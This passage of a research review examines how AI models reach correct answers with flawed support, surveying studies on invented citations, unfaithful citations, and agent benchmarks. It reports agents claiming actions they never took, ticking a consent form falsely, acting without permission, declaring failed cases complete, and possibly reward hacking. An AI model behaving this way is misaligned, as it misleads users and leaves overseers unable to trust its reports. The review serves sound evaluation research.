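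Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The timing counts against it as the main cause, because most of the increase was already there after the imitation stage, which involves no reward. However, the example answers used in that stage may themselves reflect a preference for citations. Models that follow instructions more readily would also produce more references when asked, real or not.

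A further experiment shows how a careless reward could make things worse. Naboulsi trained a simple scorer on surface features of citations, with no information about which works existed. The scorer rated the final version's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so it was mostly rewarding quantity.

### How much the checker matters

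Naboulsi checked references in two stages. A program looked up each one in databases of papers and court decisions, then a language model with web search re-examined those the program had not confirmed. On 50 references that a person had labelled blind, the program alone agreed with the labels 46% of the time. It could not distinguish works that don't exist from works missing from its databases. Adding the second stage raised agreement to 96%.

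That 96% is less impressive than it looks, because 88% of the sample was real, so a checker that approved everything would have scored 88%. On a second sample of 150, which had more invented references, the two stages together were about 72% accurate, compared with 55% for approving everything. One person supplied all the labels.

The program also called some references real when they were not. In the second sample, only 12 of 20 references that it had called real were real. Naboulsi therefore had the language model recheck 6,852 such references. This raised the trained models' rate when asked for citations from 57% to the 74% given above, although their answers had not changed.

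The language model's judgments were also inconsistent. It labeled 37% of the first 16,500 references as invented and 49% of the next 7,500, although the mix of questions and models had barely changed. It never classified a reference as a real work that fails to support the claim, which is hard to believe among tens of thousands of references. In practice, then, the study measures only whether the cited works exist.

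Other audits have had similar trouble. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws its earlier figure of 17% for untraceable references in AI survey papers, because errors in reading text from PDFs can look exactly like invented references. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models tried to classify 100 references as valid or invalid. Half were invalid, so guessing would average 50% accuracy, but the models averaged 38%. The only model above 50% caught every invalid reference but also rejected 88% of the valid ones.

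Judging whether a real work supports a claim is harder still. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on correct citations from human-written papers. The model accepted only 16% to 17% of them when given the abstract and 36% to 38% when given the full text. An audit that relied on this model's judgments would wrongly report many claims as unsupported.

### Scoring the claim and the reference together

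Suppose a model makes 100 claims with one reference each, 80 of the claims are true, and 35 of the references are invented. If all 20 false claims have invented references, the other 15 invented references belong to true claims, and the flawed-support rate is 19% (15 of 80). If all 35 belong to true claims, the rate is 44% (35 of 80). Counting invented references alone can't narrow this range.

Very few studies score both an answer's accuracy and its citations, and some of those never combine the scores. One example is *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), which tested eleven models on life-cycle assessment (LCA), a method for estimating a product's environmental impact from raw material to disposal. Seventeen practitioners wrote 168 reviews of the models' answers. They rated each answer's scientific accuracy and marked each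 citation as correct and relevant, non-existent, real but irrelevant, or impossible to access. Some models invented up to 40% of their citations, but the paper reports accuracy and citations separately, so it doesn't show how many accurate answers had invented sources.

Several models in that study invented no citations, but the samples were small, so this is weak evidence that they don't invent them. A model that invents one citation in ten has a 35% chance of inventing none in a sample of ten.

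Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, had models write a paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts and then list references for it. Models with extra training on scientific text scored lower on references than the general models they were built from. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 0.373 and its scientific version 0.231. (These are not shares of valid references, because the score also penalises short lists. Three references, all real, would score 0.75.)

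Across 15,000 paragraphs from six models, the scores for facts and for references were almost unrelated. Taken at face value, this means that a paragraph's accuracy is no sign that its references exist. However, the automatic fact-checkers agreed poorly with human readers, and noisy scores would hide a real relationship. The reference check was also lenient. It accepted any reference whose title closely matched a real work's, so a real title with the wrong authors would pass, although Naboulsi would count it as invented. A person looked at 35 of the real references and found that ten had nothing to do with the topic.

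The closest estimate of a flawed-support rate comes from law. In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, Liao (2026) gave four models 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar examination, five times each. Liao asked for reasoning but not citations, and the models usually cited statutes anyway. Each question has a known answer and a governing provision. The percentages in the table are shares of the correct answers.

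| Model | Criminal law: governing provision missing | Criminal law: only other provisions cited | Civil law: governing provision missing | Civil law: only other provisions cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 34.9% | 32% | 45.0% | 43% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 59.8% | 39% | 95.2% | 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7% | 55% | 88.1% | 80% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.3% | 42% | 88.5% | 58% |

The "missing" columns include answers that cite no statute as well as answers that cite the wrong one. The other columns come closer to measuring flawed support, but they don't show how often models invent provisions. Most of the cited provisions may well exist, and some may be relevant. Others look like guesses. On one question governed by article 1146 of the Civil Code, Gemma chose the right option all five times and cited three provisions each time, but never article 1146 and seldom the same three.

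Lucky guesses explain some of the highest rates. GPT-4o-mini got 37.1% of the civil-law questions right with four options to choose from. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, more than half of its correct answers were luck. Qwen got 74.7% right, and by the same calculation only about 11% of its correct answers were luck, far too few to account for its 43% rate. None of the four is a leading model, so the rates may be lower for newer ones.

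### Why a true claim can have an invented source

The usual explanation is that facts are common in training text and exact bibliographic records are rare, so a model can learn a fact well but barely learn the reference for it. Many documents state, in different wordings, that smoking causes lung cancer. A particular study's authors, title and year appear together only where someone cites it in full, and only one version is right.

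The errors in authors' names fit this explanation. Running text often gives only the first author and the year, and models tend to get those details right.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested the explanation with 38 models and 24 topics, from broad ones with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. They scored the accuracy of each reference and fitted the formula

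$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha\log_{10}P + \beta\log_{10}S + \gamma),$$

where *P* is the number of parameters in the model, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. For 16 models of known size, these two quantities explained 60% of the variation. But a broad topic also offers more real works to choose from, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that *S* mixes the two effects.

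*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) avoids some of that problem by using each paper's citation count. GPT-4.1's references in computer science were more accurate for highly cited papers, and almost word-perfect for those with more than about 1,000 citations. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) found that the first two references in a list are more reliable than later ones, as one would expect if models start with the works they learned best. An audit that asks for ten references will therefore tend to find a higher error rate than one that asks for two.

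These tests measured only references, so they don't show that the models knew the corresponding facts. Liao's data provide limited evidence on this. When asked directly, Qwen could name the governing provision for 50 of the 118 civil-law questions. When it answered correctly, it failed to cite that provision 23.3% of the time on those 50 questions and 64.1% of the time on the other 68.

Rarity explains why a model gets a reference wrong, but not why it gives one at all. Liao told the models in the prompt that they could leave out the article number if unsure. For three of the four models, the share of civil-law answers that cited an article fell from 71–90% to about 5%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Those models could evidently answer about as accurately without citing an article.

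## Sources and actions reported by search systems and agents

When a model can search, the works it cites usually exist, but they do not always support its claims. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) audited 4,863 citations from three models that could query ten biomedical databases. Only 0.7% led to no record. Of the rest, one model judge found that 15.9% did not support the claim attached to them, and a second judge found that 10.6% did not.

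One model wrote that the efficacy of mRNA vaccines against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%. The figure is roughly correct and the model named the right trial, but the PubMed number it gave belongs to an eye study that doesn't mention vaccines, so a reader who checked only that the link worked would have missed the error.

OpenBioRQ consists of unsettled research questions, so there are no correct answers to use as a denominator, and neither percentage is a flawed-support rate. Some of the citations may also not have come from a search. On one set of 1,969 questions, the models answered without using any tool between 20% and 31% of the time.

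### Two judges and three models

| Model that wrote the answer | Citations judged | Unsupported, according to GLM-5.1 | Unsupported, according to Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |

(The counts are for the first judge. The second judged slightly more citations.)

The overall rates mostly reflect DeepSeek-V4, which wrote 72% of the citations. Giving each model equal weight raises the first judge's figure from 15.9% to 30.0%, but that average depends heavily on GLM-5.1, which seldom cited anything. GLM-5.1 was also the first judge, and it was stricter than Claude on the other two models' citations and more lenient on its own, though it made so few that this difference is only about eight citations.

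The judges differed much more on how often a paper only partly supported a claim. GLM-5.1 rated 46.7% of citations as partly supporting the claim and 37% as fully supporting it, while Claude rated 28.1% as partial and roughly 60% as full support. When a judge re-read 25 of the partial cases under a stricter rule, it changed ten to unsupported. In a preliminary check, however, people without medical expertise flagged fewer citations than the judges did. Until experts have read a sample, Jeong treats the 15.9% as an estimate that depends on the judge.

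Jeong corrected two programming errors that would have distorted the results. The first check counted papers as missing when a database had refused a request, which overstated the number of invented references more than tenfold. Later, about 11% of the extracted "claims" turned out to be fragments of references, which the judges had marked as unsupported because there was no claim to assess.

Jeong graded each answer on a checklist that included whether it backed its main claims with real evidence. Across 879 answers, having a wrong citation showed no detectable link to meeting that requirement (risk ratio 1.07, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.31). One reason is that answers often contain both good and bad citations. Of the answers that met the requirement despite a wrong citation, 73% also had a citation that supported its claim.

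The model-written reference answers in OpenBioRQ had worse citations than the answers being tested. Nearly all of their PubMed IDs were real, but about 74% of roughly 360 sampled citations did not support the claim. Jeong therefore used these answers only to help draft the checklists. Scoring models on whether they cited the same papers would have rewarded mostly bad citations.

### Five checkers and one set of answers

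In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic checkers on the same cited answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the checker. The answers came from four open models, used either alone or with the published methods of two literature-review systems, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. All of these setups received the same retrieved passages, so the rates exclude search errors.

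The checkers mostly agreed about which citations were good but disagreed about which were bad. On 300 cited sentences, 60% to 80% of the citations that one checker flagged were acceptable to another. A typical flagged citation was for the claim that a way of fine-tuning models may need further alignment afterwards, but the cited passage only compared fine-tuning with retrieval. The apparent rate of bad citations also depends on the procedure, rising severalfold when only the opening of each passage is checked.

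Goo and colleagues used human labels rather than a majority vote to settle the disagreement, because the checkers could share the same mistakes. On 208 human-labelled scientific claims, the most lenient checker rejected 10% of the good citations and the strictest rejected 75%. They conclude that much of the rise from 3% to 18% consists of false alarms.

That may well be true, but the error rates from the labelled claims can't apply to the models' own citations. On the labelled claims, the strictest checker rejected 75% of good citations and nearly all bad ones. At those rates it would flag at least 75% of any set, but it flagged at most 18% of the models' citations. The lenient checker should have flagged at least 10% but flagged about 3%. The labelled claims were evidently much harder to judge than the models' citations. Ren and colleagues' audit of shortcuts had the same problem, and the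 true rate remains uncertain in both cases.

Goo and colleagues also propose a way to limit how many bad citations get through. A checker scores each citation, and a low score means weak support. Using a sample of citations known to be bad, they choose a cut-off score that catches a target share of them. With 99 bad citations and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. If new bad citations resemble the old ones, the rule will catch at least 90% of them on average, and it did so on similar cases. But a cut-off set using obviously irrelevant passages caught only 37% of bad citations whose passages were on the right topic, which readers are also most likely to miss.

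Other audits count different things. *SourceCheckup* (2025), an audit of medical answers, reports a much higher rate, with 50% to 90% of responses containing at least one unsupported statement. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) misquotes this range as the share of citations that their sources don't fully support.

Eswaran and colleagues measured much lower rates. They gave five models 198 questions about cryptocurrency, along with search and market-data tools, and had a model break the answers into separate claims. Between 1.2% (GLM 4.7) and 5.5% (GPT-OSS-120B) of the claims had no support anywhere in what the tools returned. This test is easier than OpenBioRQ's because a claim passes if any retrieved text supports it, even if the answer cites a different text.

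### Citations attached afterwards

A page can support a claim without being where the model got it. Some systems, for example, write the answer first and then search for sources that agree with it. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of research on text with references, found this design in 18% of the 126 approaches that used outside evidence. The most common design, at 58%, retrieves documents before writing.

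A model that retrieves documents before answering may still not use them to form its answer. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it real user questions with five Wikipedia passages each and picked a short phrase that it had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin". They pasted the phrase, with no context, into a different document and asked the question again. A model that cites documents because of their content should ignore the pasted words.

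| Where the phrase was pasted | Cited for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These rates cover only the cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time.

According to the paper's abstract, up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. But the 57% is the share of specially altered documents that Command R+ cited, so it can't be a rate for ordinary citations. The model also may not have been answering from memory, because the document it had originally cited was apparently still available. It could have taken the answer from that document and added a citation to the altered one because the words matched. The experiment does show that the model often chose citations by matching words, but showing where its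 answers came from would require changing the facts in the original source and checking whether the answer changed.

A citation found after the answer can still be good support for a claim, but it is weaker if the system looked only for pages that agree with the answer. Suppose a model generates an outdated drug dose from its training, then searches for a page that gives the same dose. It may well find one and pass over a newer page that gives a different figure. The citation will look the same as one from a search that didn't favor any dose, but it is much weaker evidence that the dose is right.

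Systems that search before answering can also leave out sources that disagree. In one example from Eswaran and colleagues, an answer gave a crypto token's highest-ever price as $0.195 without mentioning that another tool had returned $0.1812. A model trained to spot such failures found them in 5.6% to 9.6% of responses, depending on which model wrote them. All of these answers could pass a citation check, because each figure has a source.

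### Successful runs with broken rules

The support for an agent's answer includes its account of what it did, but benchmarks for agents often check only the result. In τ-bench, for example, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer, and the run generally succeeds if the company's database ends up in the right state. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 check the runs for six kinds of fault: breaking a company rule, misstating one, misreporting data, claiming an action the agent had not taken, ignoring the customer's wishes and leaving a question unanswered.

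| Agent | Retail: success | Retail: success without a fault | Airline: success | Airline: success without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs had at least one fault. Mistral beat Kimi on retail tasks until Cao and colleagues excluded these runs. They read all 131 flagged airline successes themselves and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. They did not do the same for the successes that GPT-5 had passed, so it may have missed others. (GPT-5 was also judging its own runs.)

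Many of these faults are not flawed support in this report's sense. For example, an agent that cancels a booking against company policy and truthfully says so has still given an accurate account. The closest match is when an agent claims an action that the record doesn't show. The published percentages for the airline runs are consistent with 7 such claims for GPT-5, 1 for Kimi and 14 for Mistral. The success rates imply about 120, 96 and 80 successful runs, so at most around 6%, 1% and 18% of successes contained such a claim. Misreported data, such as made-up flight details or wrong refund sums, was more common for Mistral, appearing in up to a third of its successes.

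When GPT-5 made this kind of mistake, it usually promised an action after the customer had agreed to it, then never carried it out. The benchmark may have caused some of these failures, because the simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, leaving the agent no chance to act. A run still counted as a success if the correct outcome was to change nothing.

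### False statements on the way to a correct result

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests agents on 47 simulated cases, based on real ones, in which the agent helps a patient obtain care by dealing with insurers, clinics and suppliers. A program, rather than a model judge, checks each action as it happens to see whether the agent has permission for it and evidence for the facts it uses. Every case has at least one route that follows all the rules.

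Fourteen models attempted each case three times. They reached every required outcome in 921 of the 1,974 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). The agent lacked a necessary permission in 164 of the successful runs, acted or sent a message without evidence in 126, and did something the case prohibited in 88. Some runs had more than one of these faults. Acting or sending a message without evidence, which happened in about 14% of successful runs, is the fault closest to flawed support.

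Claude Opus 5 asked a patient who wanted a mobility scooter for permission to contact his doctor's office and sign a consent form, and he agreed. The agent then ticked a box stating that he had reviewed when the consent would end and how to withdraw it, though it had never discussed either with him. Later it booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic and told the clinic that he had signed a consent covering the visit, but the consent covered only the doctor's office. All 16 successful runs of this case included a false statement on the consent form.

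Agents broke rules more often on harder cases. The share of successes with a broken rule rose from 11% on light cases to 45% on hard ones, much as flawed working becomes more common on harder mathematics problems. Ignorance of the rules mattered less and explains only some of the violations. Agents read a guide to patient consent in 76% of runs, and 29% of those runs still had a permission fault, compared with 39% of the runs in which they didn't read it. Haste doesn't seem to explain the violations, because when the same model completed the same case once with a broken rule and once without, the run that broke the rule was six steps longer on average.

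The agents' final reports did not reliably show whether the work was finished. Agents clearly stated that the case was complete in 717 reports, but 233 of these (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome. The share was 12% for Claude Opus 5 and 70% for the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. These runs failed, so they don't count towards a flawed-support rate.

### How the rules change the rate

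*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs (83%) for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had received full marks. Strict rules can easily produce a rate this high. One very common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Another was doing a sum without the required calculator, though in the published example the agent's answer was correct ($248 + $259 = $507).

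*PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a system meant to keep agents within a company's policy. An agent using it succeeded in 142 of 160 telecom runs, but 52 of those successes (37%) failed a check of the required steps and their order. *AgentLens* (2026) scores software agents' runs on how closely they follow known good solutions and how orderly the work is. The combined score separated passing runs from failing ones with 72% accuracy, so it is only a moderate guide to whether the final code works.

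At the other extreme, *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen open models on 24 office, household and technical tasks and found faults in 4% of the 276 successful runs that it could check fully. Three runs broke a process rule and eight lacked the required evidence.

Yet many successes in one of their experiments depended on luck. In twelve tasks, the first attempt to change something, such as making a booking, returned an unclear reply. The change had gone through in half of the runs. A careful agent would look up the booking before doing anything else.

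Agents received the unclear reply in 310 runs. In 235 of these, they neither successfully checked whether the action had worked nor managed to repeat it, and in 214 of those 235 they submitted their work anyway. The action had gone through in 119 of the 235 runs, and 52 of those succeeded. None of the other 116 did. The agents skipped the check about equally often in both situations, so the 52 successes depended on the action having worked the first time. They make up nearly two thirds of the 81 successes in this experiment. The benchmark faulted only 11 runs in total, so it can have faulted at most 11 of these 52.

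### Checking each claim against the record

Reports from real use are much rarer than benchmark results. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) documents one incident in which Claude Fable 5 combined accurate tables of numbers with invented claims. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, presents it as a single observation, not as evidence of how often this happens. Someone who spot-checked the numbers would have found them correct and might have trusted the rest.

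Sánchez proposes requiring a "receipt" for every statement, meaning a trace to the specific evidence behind it. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to financial agents. For each claim in an answer, an auditing model judges separately whether the agent's record supports the claim and whether the claim is true. Dividing the number of true but unsupported claims by the number of true claims would give a flawed-support rate for individual claims.

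## What an accuracy score can and cannot tell

A high benchmark score is good evidence that a model will usually answer similar questions correctly. It is much weaker evidence that the model has the skill the questions test, that it would do as well on altered questions, or that a reader could check its answers by going through the support given for them.

### Answers to similar questions

Accuracy measures how often answers are right, apart from sampling error and mistakes in the answer key. This is true even when the support for an answer is flawed, because an answer that is right by luck still counts as right. A model that gets 90% of a random sample of questions right should get about 90% of other questions from the same source right, if users ask them in the same way.

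Even rewording a problem can change whether a model solves it. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the problems in MATH-500 as originally worded, but it solved every paraphrase of only 87.2%. So it failed some paraphrase of at least 7% of the problems it had solved in the original wording. For Qwen-3 0.6B, a very small model, the figures were 62.7% and 46.1%, so the share was at least 26%. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since a model can also answer the same wording differently on a second attempt.

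### The skill being tested

To test whether correct answers reflected skill, Ren and colleagues told models not to take shortcuts. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, first with a standard prompt and then with four stricter ones. All four stricter prompts allowed a model to say that it could not solve the problem rigorously. The strictest required the model to name its method before starting, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and decline to answer if any key step was a guess. Each row of the table covers 1,008 solutions.

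| Instruction | Accuracy | Joint accuracy | Solutions flagged as shortcuts | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 22.3% | 0% |
| List of banned shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 10.5% | 13.2% |
| Prove that the answer is the only one | 37.6% | 34.1% | 9.6% | 16.5% |
| Explain the grading, allow exhaustive search where intended | 39.8% | 35.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Commit to a method first | 33.3% | 31.3% | 6.9% | 22.5% |

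With the strictest instruction, accuracy fell by 8.2 points but joint accuracy fell by only 3.4. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the lost accuracy had never reflected skill. They argue that if the models could have derived those answers properly, banning shortcuts should have raised joint accuracy.

The results for the three milder instructions support this reading well, because accuracy fell by between 1.7 and 3.9 points while joint accuracy barely changed. The results for the strictest instruction support it less well, because 3.4 of the 8.2 points lost came from correct answers that the judging panel would have accepted as sound.

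The strictest instruction also made the models poor at choosing which questions to decline. If their other answers stayed the same, they would have got about 36% of the declined questions right (8.2 of 22.5), not far below their usual 41.5%. With the instruction that explained the grading, they would have got only 13% right (1.7 of 13.1).

The drawback of the instructions is clearest in physics. The panel had flagged only 5.2% of the correct physics answers under the standard prompt, so there was little for the instructions to expose. All four still lowered joint accuracy in physics. The strictest cut it from 26.7% to 20.9%, which accounts for most of the fall in accuracy from 28.1% to 21.2%.

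Most of the overall fall in joint accuracy also comes from one model, Claude Opus 4.7, which dropped from 41.2% to 33.0% under the strictest instruction. Gemini dropped only from 43.2% to 42.6%. But Opus scored 43.2% when the prompt explained the grading, so it was clearly capable of sound work that it didn't produce under the strictest instruction.

A model that takes a shortcut may still have the skill to solve the problem properly. On competition mathematics, joint accuracy rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when the prompt required proof that no other answer was possible. On competition chemistry, it rose from 52.4% to 64.3% when the grading was explained, though that is only five more answers out of 42. The models could apparently derive some answers that they would otherwise have guessed.

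No prompt in the experiment allowed models to decline without also discouraging shortcuts, so the effects of these two instructions can't be separated. The instructions and the panel's criteria also came from the same expert labels, so the prompts revealed roughly what the panel would look for. Some shortcuts may have become better disguised instead of disappearing. If so, the true joint accuracy under these instructions was lower than the table shows.

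Overall, the models' accuracy overstated how often they could derive an answer. It is unclear by how much, because a model's score under a strict instruction also depends on how it reacts to that instruction.

### Altered questions

A wrong method can work for one set of numbers and fail for another. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) gives an example from schoolwork. When asked for (−8) − (−5), some pupils reason that 8 minus 5 is 3 and "it's negative", so the answer is −3. That is correct, but the same rule fails on (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3.

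A model's correct answers might therefore break more easily when their support is flawed. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) ran the closest test, reported in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve equations in two ways. One version listed only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides". The other also wrote out the new equation after each operation.

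The version that listed only operations got 58.7% of the answers right, hardly better than a model trained to answer with no working (56.4%), and 16.6% of its correct answers had wrong working. Its accuracy fell quickly as problems got longer. The version that wrote out each equation got 97.3% right, and none of its correct answers had wrong working. Its accuracy fell only when problems were longer than any it had trained on.

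The result reversed when the researchers inserted random operations into the working as the model wrote it. A careful solver would have to undo these operations. At the highest rate of insertion, the version that listed only operations got 428 answers right and the other got 190. The operations-only version's answers barely depended on its working, so spoiling the working did less harm. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) found a similar difference in chess. Corrupting a model's written estimates of its chances of winning changed its move in over 93% of positions if the model had trained on checkable steps. For a comparison model, the figure was only 41.5%. Sound working can therefore make a model more reliable on new questions but more likely to go wrong when something corrupts a step.

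Other researchers have studied whether a model that answers a question correctly still does so when the question is changed, but without checking the model's working. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) presents a competition to predict this for olympiad problems from a model's internal activity and other signals. The two initial methods were right 58% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

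The organisers call a correct answer "spurious" if at least one kind of rewrite of the problem lowers the model's accuracy by 25 points or more. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, an entry by Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), suggests that whether an answer is spurious depends more on the problem than on the model. When two of four small open models were labelled on the same problem, they got the same label in all 20 pairs.

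"Spurious" doesn't mean that the original answer had flawed support, though. The rewrite that most often decided the label added a premise contradicting the rest of the problem, so that the right response was to report that no solution exists. A model could derive the original answer perfectly and still miss the contradiction. On a separate set of contest problems with contradictions added, one of the four models noticed none of them in 274 responses and repeated the original answer in 44%. (The finding about which rewrite mattered most rests on only seven problems.)

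*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) measured both answers and reasoning on a graduate economics exam. Adding a misleading passage cut the share of correct answers from 62.2% to 49.1%, and the share with reasoning equivalent to the reference solution from 57.9% to 45.9%. If correct answers with flawed reasoning had been much more fragile than those with sound reasoning, the gap between the two shares should have almost closed. It shrank from 4.3 points to 3.2, roughly in line with the fall in accuracy. This is only weak evidence against a large difference in fragility, because averages don't show which answers changed.

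*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) shows how whether an unsupported answer is right can depend on a fact the model hasn't seen. Qwen3-32B had to pick a candidate from a small table with one missing entry, which it could look up with a single tool call. Across 64 cases where the entry mattered, the model answered 21 times without looking it up, and 11 of those answers were right. The near-even split comes from the design, because each table had two possible hidden entries, one that made the model's choice right and one that made it wrong. The model got 54 of the 64 cases right (84%), but 11 of those 54 answers were unsupported, a flawed-support rate of 20%.

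Bronder also asked 256 new questions twice each. The model gave an unsupported answer to 31 of them at least once, but to only two both times. Asking the same question in a new conversation can therefore change whether the answer has support. Another turn in the same conversation helped only when it brought new information. An uninformative reply from the tool changed none of the 33 unsupported answers, while contrary evidence changed all of them. The tasks were artificial, however, and a second model, Gemma 4, looked up the missing entry every time.

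None of these studies sorts one model's correct answers by how sound their support is and then changes the questions to see which ones the model still gets right. It is plausible that the model would fail first on the questions where its support was flawed, but there is little evidence for this.

### Checking answers by their support

Consider two models that both answer 90% of questions correctly, with flawed-support rates of 5% and 30%. If all their wrong answers also have flawed support, 100 answers from each divide as follows:

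| | 5% flawed-support rate | 30% flawed-support rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with sound support | 85.5 | 63 |
| Right, with flawed support | 4.5 | 27 |
| Wrong | 10 | 10 |

Someone who accepts every answer gets 90 right answers from either model, but someone who checks the support and redoes every answer that fails will redo 14.5 answers from one model and 37 from the other. At half an hour each, that takes about 7 hours for the first model and 18.5 for the second.

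A flaw is also a better warning of a wrong answer from the first model than from the other. Only 31% of the first model's flawed answers are right (4.5 of 14.5), compared with 73% of the other model's (27 of 37). Readers of the other model's answers may therefore learn to ignore flaws.

All this assumes that readers check the support and notice the flaws. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each person saw one kind of support, with 25 people per group. The published percentages imply these results for every 100 answers:

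| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted, of 50 | Wrong answers accepted, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 27 |
| Reasoning trace | 37 | 27 |
| Summary of the trace | 33 | 26 |
| Argument for the answer | 37 | 29 |
| Arguments for and against | 34 | 23 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures fit this conclusion poorly for traces, which made people more likely to accept right answers but not wrong ones. Traces also did no better than a bare answer at helping people reject wrong answers. Only the arguments for and against seem to have helped much with that. The groups were small, so differences of a few answers could be chance.

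Larger studies also find that explanations rarely help people spot wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of people's decisions that followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often as before.

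Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. But only explanations of wrong answers contained such contradictions, so the study can't show what happens when a reader finds a flaw in the explanation of a right answer. The only direct evidence here comes from an earlier study described in *AI Knows Best?* (2025). When the AI's decision was correct but its explanation was flawed, most people tried to reconcile the two and did not immediately doubt the decision.

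Citations can also increase people's trust in an answer without supporting it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations reported less trust, though they may have checked because they were already suspicious. In *Search Arena* (2025), where users choose between two models' responses, irrelevant citations increased a response's appeal almost as much as supporting ones did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29).

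Readers of scientific answers seem to be more careful. In *SciArena* (2025), which uses questions about scientific literature, supporting citations made a response more popular and irrelevant citations made it less popular. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people marked down responses whose citations didn't match the reference list. Both studies measure preference, not whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

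### The case for scoring only the answer

Many users need only the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on reasoning models: "It's more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do". In the same article, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell points to AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are useful although nobody knows exactly how it makes them. She also says people want the right answer for the right reason, so that they can trust these systems.

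The first view is reasonable for someone asking questions like those on the test. If 90% accuracy is good enough, flawed support does that person no harm. AlphaFold's users can compare its predictions with experiments, but a doctor or lawyer often has no comparable check when a decision is due, and may have only the support to judge the answer by.

In some cases, most flaws are harmless. Of the 24 errors that Yeadon and colleagues found behind correct physics answers, only two left the answer without a valid argument. Counting just those two would raise joint accuracy from 55% to 64%, close to the final-answer accuracy of 65%. This is a good reason to report how severe flaws are, but they aren't mostly harmless in every case. About a third of o3's correct answers in the Open Proof Corpus lacked a valid proof, and no later step in an answer can repair an invented reference.

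Judges of support make more mistakes than answer keys do, which is a fair criticism of process grading. Ren and colleagues' panel disagreed with experts on about a quarter of solutions, while the experts found only about 3% of the questions faulty, though other reviews of Humanity's Last Exam found far more. Final-answer accuracy is therefore usually the more precise number, but it doesn't measure how many answers have sound support. Experts can estimate that from a modest sample without relying on a model judge.

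A computer-checked proof removes the problem because a program such as Lean verifies every step. The proof is both the answer and its support, so accuracy equals joint accuracy. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus works this way. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that translating ordinary problems into a formal language was still difficult. Someone must also check that the formal statement matches the question. Where the translation can be done and checked, there is little reason to grade informal working instead, but no equivalent check exists for a diagnosis from a scan or a reading of a contract.

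### What to report, and what it costs

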